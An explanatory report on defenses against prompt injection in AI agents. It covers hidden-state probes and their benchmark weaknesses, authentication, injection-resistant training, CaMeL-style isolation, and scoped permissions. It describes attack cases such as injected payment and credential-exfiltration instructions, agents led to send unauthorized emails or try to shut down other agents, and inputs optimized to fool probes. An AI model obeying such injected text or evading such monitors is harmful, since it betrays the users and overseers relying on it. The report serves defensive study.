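Probes add little computation because the model computes its hidden states anyway, so the only extra work is running the probe itself (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). A probe can therefore serve as a fast filter in front of a slower judge, where a false alarm leads to one more check and doesn't interrupt the task.

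The hidden state exists only after the model has read the email, so the probe can't keep the text from the model. The surrounding software has to hold the agent's next action until the probe, and the judge if needed, has finished.

### TaskTracker and Attention Tracker

*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduced TaskTracker, which records the last token's hidden state after the model has processed only the user's task, and again after it has also processed the outside text. A classifier then examines the difference between the two readings. The researchers also asked the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, so that a new task in the outside text should change the second reading.

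Attention Tracker, by Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), uses attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In some heads, attention shifts from the user's instruction to an injected one. To find them, the researchers measured how much attention each head paid to the user's instruction in normal and attacked examples. They kept a head if

m_N − k·s_N > m_A + k·s_A,

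where m is the average attention, s is its standard deviation, N and A stand for normal and attacked, and k sets how far apart the two groups must be. A low average across the chosen heads suggests an injection.

Attention Tracker needs little training data. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) chose its attention heads with just 30 normal sentences and 30 synthetic injections. But it had to use a basic implementation of attention, because the optimized software that normally speeds up a model doesn't return the attention weights. The original tests also used single exchanges. An October 2026 paper, *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, describes its evaluation as the first in a realistic agent setting.

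### A high score without the model

Researchers usually measure probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen injected example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Dong and colleagues' probes reached 0.93 to 0.98 on agents that take several steps.

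In October 2026, Kale and Vishwanath showed that such scores can be misleading. They ran six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters as agents in AgentDojo's four simulated applications. They combined every user task with every attacker task and six styles of injection, and added runs without an injection, for about 23,000 runs per model.

The usual evaluation takes its harmless examples from the same attacked runs, at moments before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on. Apart from the injection, these moments differ from the attack in their position in the conversation, and the agent has usually just read less text.

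Kale and Vishwanath tested how much these differences matter with a classifier that received only seven numbers. Four gave the moment's position in the run, and the other three measured how long the prompt and tool outputs were. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the 0.97 to 1.00 of the probes that read the hidden states. The four position numbers alone reached 0.80 to 0.86.

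Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) gave a similar warning in June in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, based on one model that worked on web pages. The new result extends it to six text agents. In both cases, the easy cues come from how a benchmark places its attacks. An outsider who emails the wholesaler has no reason to plant the attack text at the same step each time.

### Five versions of one bill

To find out what the probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath changed the text and kept the moment fixed. In one task, a user asks the agent to pay December's bill, and the agent opens the file. The researchers scored the probe at that point with five versions of the file:

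- In the real attack, the bill contains a formatted block, signed with the user's name, that tells the agent to first send money to an outsider's account.
- The clean twin is the same bill without the injection. It lists a car rental for 98.70.
- The harmless look-alike has the same block and signature, but the message only mentions that a planning meeting has moved to Friday.
- The harmless instruction asks a human reader to bring a laptop to Thursday's workshop.
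- The plain-text attack makes the outsider's request without the block around it.

A good probe flags only the real attack and the plain-text attack. The table gives the median share flagged across the six models, at the default threshold of 0.5. For familiar applications, the probe was trained on other tasks from the same four applications. For new applications, it was trained on two and tested on the other two.

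| Version | Should the probe flag it? | Standard probe, familiar | Matched negatives, familiar | Standard probe, new | Matched negatives, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | No | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | No | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | No | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | Yes | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probes, which Kale and Vishwanath trained using Dong and colleagues' method, flagged almost everything at these moments. Most of their alarms on clean twins came from ordinary bills and messages with no injection.

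The standard probes had still learned something about injections. When Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its clean twin, the probes had a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications, while the classifier based on position and length dropped to between 0.65 and 0.75. A probe can have an AUROC of 0.87 and a false-alarm rate of 80% because AUROC measures only the order of the scores. If an attack scores 0.99 and its twin 0.90, the probe ranks them correctly but flags both.

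### Training with matched negatives

To fix this, Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data as negatives, meaning examples the probe should learn not to flag. These match the attacks in position or formatting, so the probe can no longer rely on either. The researchers also added every other moment from the clean runs, and plain-text attacks as positives. In familiar applications, this added roughly 2,000 to 2,500 examples per model, on top of at least 17,000.

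They also changed how they fitted the probe, using a logistic regression that penalizes large weights. To separate the effect of this change from that of the new data, they also trained the new classifier on the old data. Depending on the model, it flagged 41–80% of clean twins and 92–98% of look-alikes. When trained on the new data, with matched negatives, it flagged 4–27% of clean twins and 3–16% of look-alikes, so the new data accounts for the drop.

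Each addition addressed a different problem. Adding only clean twins reduced alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation reduced alarms on twins only to 45%. Adding only look-alikes reduced alarms on them from 96% to 12%.

The correction for formatting was incomplete. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two attack styles for which the probe had seen no harmless examples, it flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, down from 92% when it was trained on the old data. An operator would need harmless training examples in many attack formats, including ones that attackers haven't used yet.

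Kale and Vishwanath also measured how many attacks the new probe caught. They counted only attacks that the agent had followed, and set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. In familiar applications, the new probe caught a median of 95% of these attacks, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of this gain came from the fitting method, since the new classifier trained on the old data caught 91%.

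These percentages are based on only 48 to 163 successful attacks per model. For Qwen3.5-9B, the probe with matched negatives caught 84%, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 98%. The improvement over the standard probe was statistically clear for three of the six models.

### New applications

Matched negatives also kept false alarms low in applications outside the probe's training data, but detection varied by model. The next table compares the probes at a threshold where each flags 5% of clean twins. This makes their detection rates comparable, but an operator couldn't use the threshold in practice because setting it requires labeled test cases.

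| Model | Standard probe, familiar | Matched negatives, familiar | Standard probe, new | Matched negatives, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 98% | 78% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7% | 96% | 23% | 31% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 36% | 80% | 59% | 54% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 50% | 95% | 62% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90% | 97% | 91% | 91% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69% | 88% | 30% | 82% |

The new probe caught more attacks on every model in familiar applications. In new applications, it did much better on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4 and slightly worse on the two Nemotron models. On Qwen3.5, it went from catching nearly every attack to missing more than two-thirds. Training on three applications instead of two made little difference.

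Some of these misses would have done no harm. For four of the six models, the agents had mostly ignored the attacks the probe missed. On Qwen3.5, at a threshold that flagged 1% of the new application's normal outputs, the agent had followed 8% of the missed attacks and 49% of those the probe caught. On Gemma-4, the agent had followed missed attacks as often as caught ones (7% of each).

Which probe did better also depended on the threshold. With a threshold taken from the training applications, the new probe caught a median of 82% of successful attacks in new applications, against 80% for the standard one. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold using the new application's own normal outputs, the standard probe did better, with 87% against 74%. That threshold is strict enough to exceed the scores of most clean twins, which hides most of the standard probe's weakness.

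That advantage could come with many second checks if real tool outputs often contain harmless instructions, as business email does. Kale and Vishwanath projected that if a quarter of normal outputs contained one, the standard probe would require 54,000 second checks per million outputs at this threshold, compared with 33,000 for the new probe.

### The bill for second checks

Kale and Vishwanath estimated how long the judge would spend checking outputs flagged by each probe, assuming that 1% of tool outputs contain an attack and that each check takes one second. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe would send the judge 315,000 of every million outputs, which would take about 88 hours to check. The probe with matched negatives would send 74,000, which would take about 21 hours.

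The stricter threshold taken from the training applications would reduce checking time even more. The standard probe would send about 20,000 outputs for checking and the new probe about 21,000, and either set would take less than six hours to check. An operator who already uses a strict threshold would therefore get better detection from the new probe, but would not save checking time on ordinary traffic.

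The assumed rate of 10,000 attacks in a million outputs is much higher than the rate on web pages. At the assumed rate, up to 48% of the new probe's 21,000 alarms could be real, but at the rate on web pages almost none would be.

### Whether hidden states are necessary

Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple text filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output. With the same matched negatives, the filter did better than the probe on most measures in familiar applications. It flagged 8% of clean twins and 4% of look-alikes, and caught a median of 100% of successful attacks at the threshold from the training applications. The probe flagged 96% of plain-text attacks, compared with 85% for the filter.

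AgentDojo may have made attacks too easy for the filter to detect. It uses the same bank account or email address for the attacker throughout each application, so a word counter can learn to recognize that detail. The probe may also have benefited from it. In new applications, where the details differed, the filter caught only 38% of successful attacks with the old threshold, compared with the probe's 82%. With a threshold set on the new application's traffic, the filter again caught more, 87% compared with the probe's 74%.

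The case for reading hidden states therefore depends on using less computation and on having a threshold that still works when the application changes. Kale and Vishwanath didn't compare their probe with a trained text detector such as Prompt Guard, so it is unclear whether a probe would outperform the best text-only detectors.

### Probes in Anthropic's products

Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes in many of its products. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one on the company's servers that scans files, web pages and other tool outputs before they enter the agent's context. If the content looks like an injection, the probe adds a message warning Claude to treat it with suspicion and keep to the user's request. A separate classifier reviews Claude's actions, as in Claude in Chrome.

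Kale and Vishwanath cite Anthropic as an example of probes in production, but Anthropic's article, *How we contain Claude across products*, doesn't say that the probe reads Claude's hidden states. It says the classifier that inspects tool results "can be a small, fast model", separate from the one doing the reasoning. Anthropic's results are therefore good evidence for screening tool outputs, but only weak evidence for linear probes.

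Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares attacks with and without the probes. In the hardest coding test, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. The probes reduced the share of successful attempts from 90.9% to 18.2% for Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking, and from 19.5% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking.

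With probes, Fable 5.1's attack success rate fell from 56.9% to 12.8%, but that result provides little evidence about Fable itself. Another safety filter had sent about 64% of Fable's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every attack that succeeded without probes was in a request handled by that model.

Even with the probes on, the attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 36 against Fable 5.1. Anthropic describes the test as deliberately permissive, and an outsider would rarely get 200 attempts at one company's agent without being noticed. In a separate test where the agent operated a computer through its screen, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.07% of the time with or without the probes, so the probes had almost nothing to prevent.

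The system card gives no false-positive rate for the probes in its account of these tests. The article on auto mode gives one only for the classifier that reviews actions. A false alarm is less disruptive if it adds a warning than if it stops the task, but an operator can't tell from these figures how often the probes raise one.

### Limits on using a probe

A company can run its own probe only if it has access to the model's hidden states, which usually means hosting an open model itself. If the wholesaler rents a model through a provider's interface, it has to rely on whatever detector the provider runs. A company that changes models also has to train a new probe, because the weights in w fit only one model's hidden states.

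A probe can fail when the inputs change, even if the model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained to detect misuse in short texts didn't work reliably on long ones. Kale and Vishwanath used one benchmark and one system prompt, so their results may not carry over to an agent that reads long documents under a different system prompt.

A probe that screens tool outputs also misses an attack that arrives as the user's own request. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that included instructions to send out credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic concluded that its model-based defenses had nothing unusual to detect because the instructions came from the user, and that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

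Attackers can also adapt to the probe. Bailey and colleagues showed that an attacker can optimize an input so that the hidden states look harmless. Kale and Vishwanath cite this work but didn't test such attacks. All their injections used fixed templates, and matched negatives weren't designed to stop someone who targets the probe. These attacks are harder to rule out with open models, because an attacker can download the model and study its hidden states. The operator can keep the probe's weights secret, but it is unknown how much protection that would add.

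## What authentication can and cannot do about injected text

A login either succeeds or fails, while a detector can only estimate whether a passage is an attack. But a login identifies who opened a channel, not who wrote the text sent through it. When Mira asks for a summary of a supplier's email, her request and the mail server's reply are both genuine, even if an attacker wrote the email.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference with two graphs. A delegation graph shows who passed authority to whom, here from Mira to the assistant to the payment tool. A provenance graph shows where content came from and where it can flow. The mailbox belongs in both because the assistant needs permission to read it and it contains text from strangers. Surapani and colleagues argue that software should check both graphs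 before each tool call. A valid permission shows that the assistant may make payments, but not that the text behind a particular payment was allowed to trigger it.

A company can authenticate some text. A digital signature on an email can show that it came from the supplier's account and that nobody changed it on the way. It can't show whether an intruder was using the account, and it doesn't give the supplier any authority over the wholesaler's assistant. Software outside the model has to check the signature, because anyone can write an email claiming to be the supplier.

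### Which attacks an identity check would have stopped

The table lists cases from earlier sections that can test this argument, along with an internal chatbot described in *As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter* by the security company Praetorian. Praetorian found that users had to log in, but the server didn't check that the account named in a request belonged to the sender. Praetorian could therefore get summaries of other people's conversations. The chatbot had an injection filter and a system prompt with safety rules, but neither addressed the missing check.

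In the table, an identity check means verifying which person, program or website sent a request and using the result to decide what the sender may do.

| Effect of a working check | Case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | Private model and tool servers open to strangers | The server would have refused callers without credentials |
| Prevented | Session hijacking in oatpp-mcp | The server would have accepted requests only from the session's owner |
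| Prevented | Impersonation on ServiceNow | Knowing an employee's email address would not have been enough |
| Prevented | Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome | The extension would have ignored clicks made by code |
| Prevented | The chatbot tested by Praetorian | The server would have matched the account to the logged-in user |
| Limited | The Ollama memory bug | Only people with a login could have used it |
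| Limited | McKinsey's Lilli | An outsider would have needed a login to reach the database flaw |
| Limited | Moltbook | Strangers could not have edited others' posts, but could have written their own |
| Limited | OAuth flaws in MCP servers | Users could still have approved an outsider's program |
| Limited | Prompts in ChatGPT links, including AgentForger | The site could have rejected some links, but the user and the page were genuine |
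| Not affected | EchoLeak | The employee was logged in, and anyone can send an email |
| Not affected | ShadowLeak | The user had asked Deep Research to read the mailbox |
| Not affected | Most injections on public web pages | The site's owner wrote them, so checking the site would confirm the author |
| Not affected | Anthropic's February exercise | The employee really did send the prompt |

In the cases that an authentication check would have prevented, the attacker sent a request, whereas in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak a legitimate request brought the model content that the attacker had supplied earlier.

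*Caging the Agents* (2026) recounts two attacks from an earlier study of autonomous agents. In the first, an outsider took over an agent by changing their display name in a chat, which a check of the underlying account would have caught. In the second, an outsider persuaded an agent to adopt rules kept in a document that outsiders could edit. Instructions later added to the document made the agent try to shut down other agents and send unauthorized emails. Verifying the outsider's name would not have prevented this, because the agent had agreed to follow the document.

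The table doesn't show how common each group is, because researchers choose what to investigate. A study of security reports about the agent framework OpenClaw, *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), found that injection made up 16.7% of the weaknesses it could classify. That category includes ordinary failures to validate input, so the share for prompt injection alone is smaller. Many of the other reports described exposed servers, weak authentication and excessive permissions, so fixing access is worthwhile even though it doesn't solve injection.

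### Training models to ignore instructions in data

StruQ, an early method, combines tags and training, as the role rankings described in the first section do, but it separates text into only two kinds, trusted instructions and outside data. The software that assembles the prompt prevents data from closing its own section and opening a trusted one, and the model learns to follow only instructions in the trusted section.

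SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers. In one example, a user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data, and the data contains "omelette" followed by an unrelated question about yoga. The preferred answer, y₊, is the recipe, and the rejected answer, y₋, is about yoga. For the full prompt x, training reduces

−log σ(β log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)]),

where π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and β controls the strength of the comparison. The quantity falls as the recipe becomes more likely, relative to its starting point, than the answer about yoga.

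The early results are now mainly of historical interest. *SecAlign* (2024) reported that StruQ stopped simple attacks but not those optimized against the model, and that SecAlign cut the success rate of optimized attacks by a factor of more than four. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) noted that the published success rates for both methods came mainly from tests of a single injected instruction. When it tested the methods more broadly, optimized attacks succeeded much more often.

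SecAlign also made agents less useful. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that it reduced the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed by Llama-3.3-70B from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training examples had always placed the injection at the end, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent is often the user's own request. Chen and colleagues moved about half the injections to the beginning and used the model's own answers as training examples. The resulting model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% before any such training. On the newer Qwen3.6-27B, however, the same training slightly lowered task completion, from 89.7% to 87.6%.

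These success rates are for fixed attacks. When attackers could use the model's internal calculations to search for effective wording, 47.1% of their attacks on the retrained Llama model still succeeded in a test of simple instructions. Chen and colleagues conclude that prompt injection "is not solved".

*SecOPD* (August 2026), the most recent result, trains the model with more detailed feedback on answers it generates itself. On Qwen3.6-27B, a strong adaptive attack succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. Usefulness stayed within a few percentage points of the untrained model's. This is a large improvement, but the training only makes the model less likely to obey injected text, and a different attack may succeed more often.

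Training a model to resist injections can also have side effects that the usual tests miss. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes a test in which models had a tool for sending email but were asked only to summarize messages. When a message claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, the ordinary Llama model sent an email in 54.0% of cases, and the version trained to resist injections did so in 88.2%. In a separate test, both models were asked to report suspicious messages. The trained model obeyed none of the injections, but it reported only 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model. An operator who relies on the trained model's warnings would therefore learn of fewer attacks.

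### Planning before the model reads the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. If the wholesaler used it, a planning model would receive Mira's request and the list of tools, but not the supplier's email. It would write a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the total, compares it with the order and, if they match, pays the account on file. A separate model with no access to tools would read the email and return the total. An ordinary software interpreter would run the program and call the tools.

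If the email contained an instruction to change the supplier's bank details, the assistant would not carry it out, because the program has no step for that. This property, called control-flow integrity, holds whatever the email contains, as long as the interpreter works correctly and the planning model sees only trusted text.

The email could still contain a false total or account number, so the interpreter attaches a record to every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the record lists where the value came from and who may read it, and a policy uses it to allow or deny each tool call. The wholesaler could forbid payments to any account number taken from an email. These records apply Hardy's idea of capabilities, with permission tied to a particular piece of data rather than to the whole program. They protect only against what the policy covers, so a false invoice total might still get through.

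*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL is harder to use there because the planner has no access to the screen, so its plan has to cover every likely situation in advance. A typical plan contained 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo.

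Foerster and colleagues tested the protected agents on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. The agents solved 62 (57%) with five attempts at each task, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. An attacker could also mislead the model that reads the screen, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice, and so make the program follow the wrong one of its prepared branches.

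Some tasks don't fit this design. If Mira asks the assistant to follow a supplier's returns procedure, the planner can't write the program without reading the procedure. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email saying that a department head has approved a refund. Strict isolation would prevent the agent from acting on the approval even if it was real.

The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. The coordinator put the database's text into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. An injection in the database therefore made the notification agent email the applicants'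 details to an outsider as well. The request came from the right caller, but the notification agent could not tell which words the caller had written and which came from the database.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents separately. In their October 2026 tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent individually, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The separation made the agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models.

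### Confirmation outside the conversation

The application can also ask Mira to approve an action before the tool runs. This guarantees that the action won't happen without approval, as long as the agent can't give the approval itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that text planted in web pages made browser agents authorize access not mentioned in their tasks. Mira therefore has to give her approval somewhere the agent can't reach, such as in a prompt on her phone.

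The prompt should show the exact inputs the payment tool will receive. If the model wrote the description instead, an injection could make a payment to a new account sound routine. Even with an accurate prompt, Mira has to notice that the account is wrong. To check a change of bank details, she could call the supplier on a number the wholesaler already had, since the email might contain a false one.

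To avoid wearing users down with requests, an application can ask for approval only when a task combines several risks. Poireault describes a rule from Meta that an agent should have human approval before it combines all three of these properties in one session: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor quoted in the article, calls such rules helpful but warns that researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the properties. With CaMeL, Mira can instead approve the whole plan once before it runs.

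### Separate identities and short-lived permissions

An assistant that uses Mira's account can do everything she can, and its actions appear in the logs as hers. With a separate identity, the assistant can hold a permission that names both it and Mira and covers one task. The permission might let it read one supplier's invoices and schedule a single payment to an account on file, then expire after ten minutes. Injected text could still make the assistant misuse that permission, but not change bank details or read other suppliers' contracts.

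Enforcing such a limit is more reliable than telling the model about it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked for one permitted task and one unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of them. When the user had stated that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A mail tool that refused outside addresses would have blocked the message every time, whichever model the agent used.

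*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a more flexible version. A server compares each action with a record of what the user wanted, and can hide a tool, refuse a call or send it for review. *NetInjectBench* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that manage computer networks. The model may reason about untrusted text, but permission for high-impact actions should come from a separate source.

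Such limits can fail if operators draw them too broadly. Fogel told Infosecurity Magazine that lists of approved commands had made some injections easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on them. Fogel recommends credentials that expire quickly, cryptographic proof of an agent's identity, and ways to stop an agent as fast as it can act. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, identify two missing safeguards among the main remaining gaps: checks at each tool call, and limits on what an agent can accumulate through many steps that are each allowed.

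Under the July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules, when a server uses authorization, a client should request only the permissions it needs. If a later step needs more access, the server refuses the call and lists the missing permissions, and the client can request a new token. The client should include its earlier permissions in that request to avoid losing them. An agent on a long task could therefore gradually build up broad access.

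Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the revision applies established login practices to agents without introducing fundamentally new ones. The revision also clarifies how clients can obtain refresh tokens, which let a program renew its access after the user has left. Refresh tokens are useful for long tasks, but they weaken the protection of a short expiry time because an agent under an attacker's influence may be able to keep renewing its access.

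Public guidance is less developed. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposes a project to demonstrate how companies can identify agents, link them to the people they act for, limit their rights, and track the origin of prompts and data. Much of the draft consists of questions, such as how to grant the fewest necessary rights to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and which controls prevent injections and which limit the damage afterwards. The project would begin with agents inside companies and exclude agents from untrusted outside sources.

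The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a conference listing for a NIST talk on 10 November. The listing still described the demonstration project as planned, so companies have a list of relevant standards from NIST but not yet the tested example designs the project is meant to produce.

### Can training make the risk acceptable?

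Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that injection may never be fully preventable and that designers should limit its consequences. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support this with an argument about claims that an agent can't verify. Suppose two people email an agent to say that a manager has approved a refund, and only one of them is telling the truth. If the emails look the same in every way the agent can check, it must pay each sender with the same probability, p. It then wrongly pays the dishonest sender with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest one with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1 for any p, so better training can only reduce one by increasing the other.

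The argument doesn't prove that such pairs exist in every deployment. If the company keeps approvals in a system the agent's software can query, the agent can tell the two emails apart. Authentication helps with injected text here because it turns a claim in an email into something software can check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this but expect attackers to find claims that the available checks don't cover. In their tests, an attacking model that could revise its emails got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorized message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails.

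The argument for training and detection is that the measured risk has fallen quickly. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. By July, according to The Decoder, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model. But Opus 5 did much worse in the harder coding test described in the previous section, even with Anthropic's probes running.

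Whether a low success rate is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the wholesaler receives 1,000 hostile emails in a year and 1% of them succeed. If the assistant only writes summaries, staff receive ten misleading summaries, which they may be able to correct. If each success sends $18,400 to the wrong account, the wholesaler loses $184,000. Better training might reduce the rate to 0.1% and the loss to $18,400, until attackers adapt or send more emails. A payment tool that rejects any account the wholesaler hasn't verified separately would prevent those payments at either rate.

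The evidence therefore favors limits outside the model for hard-to-reverse actions such as payments, with training and detection as additional protection. Training and detection matter more for summaries, because a limit on tools can't stop an email from distorting what the assistant tells Mira.
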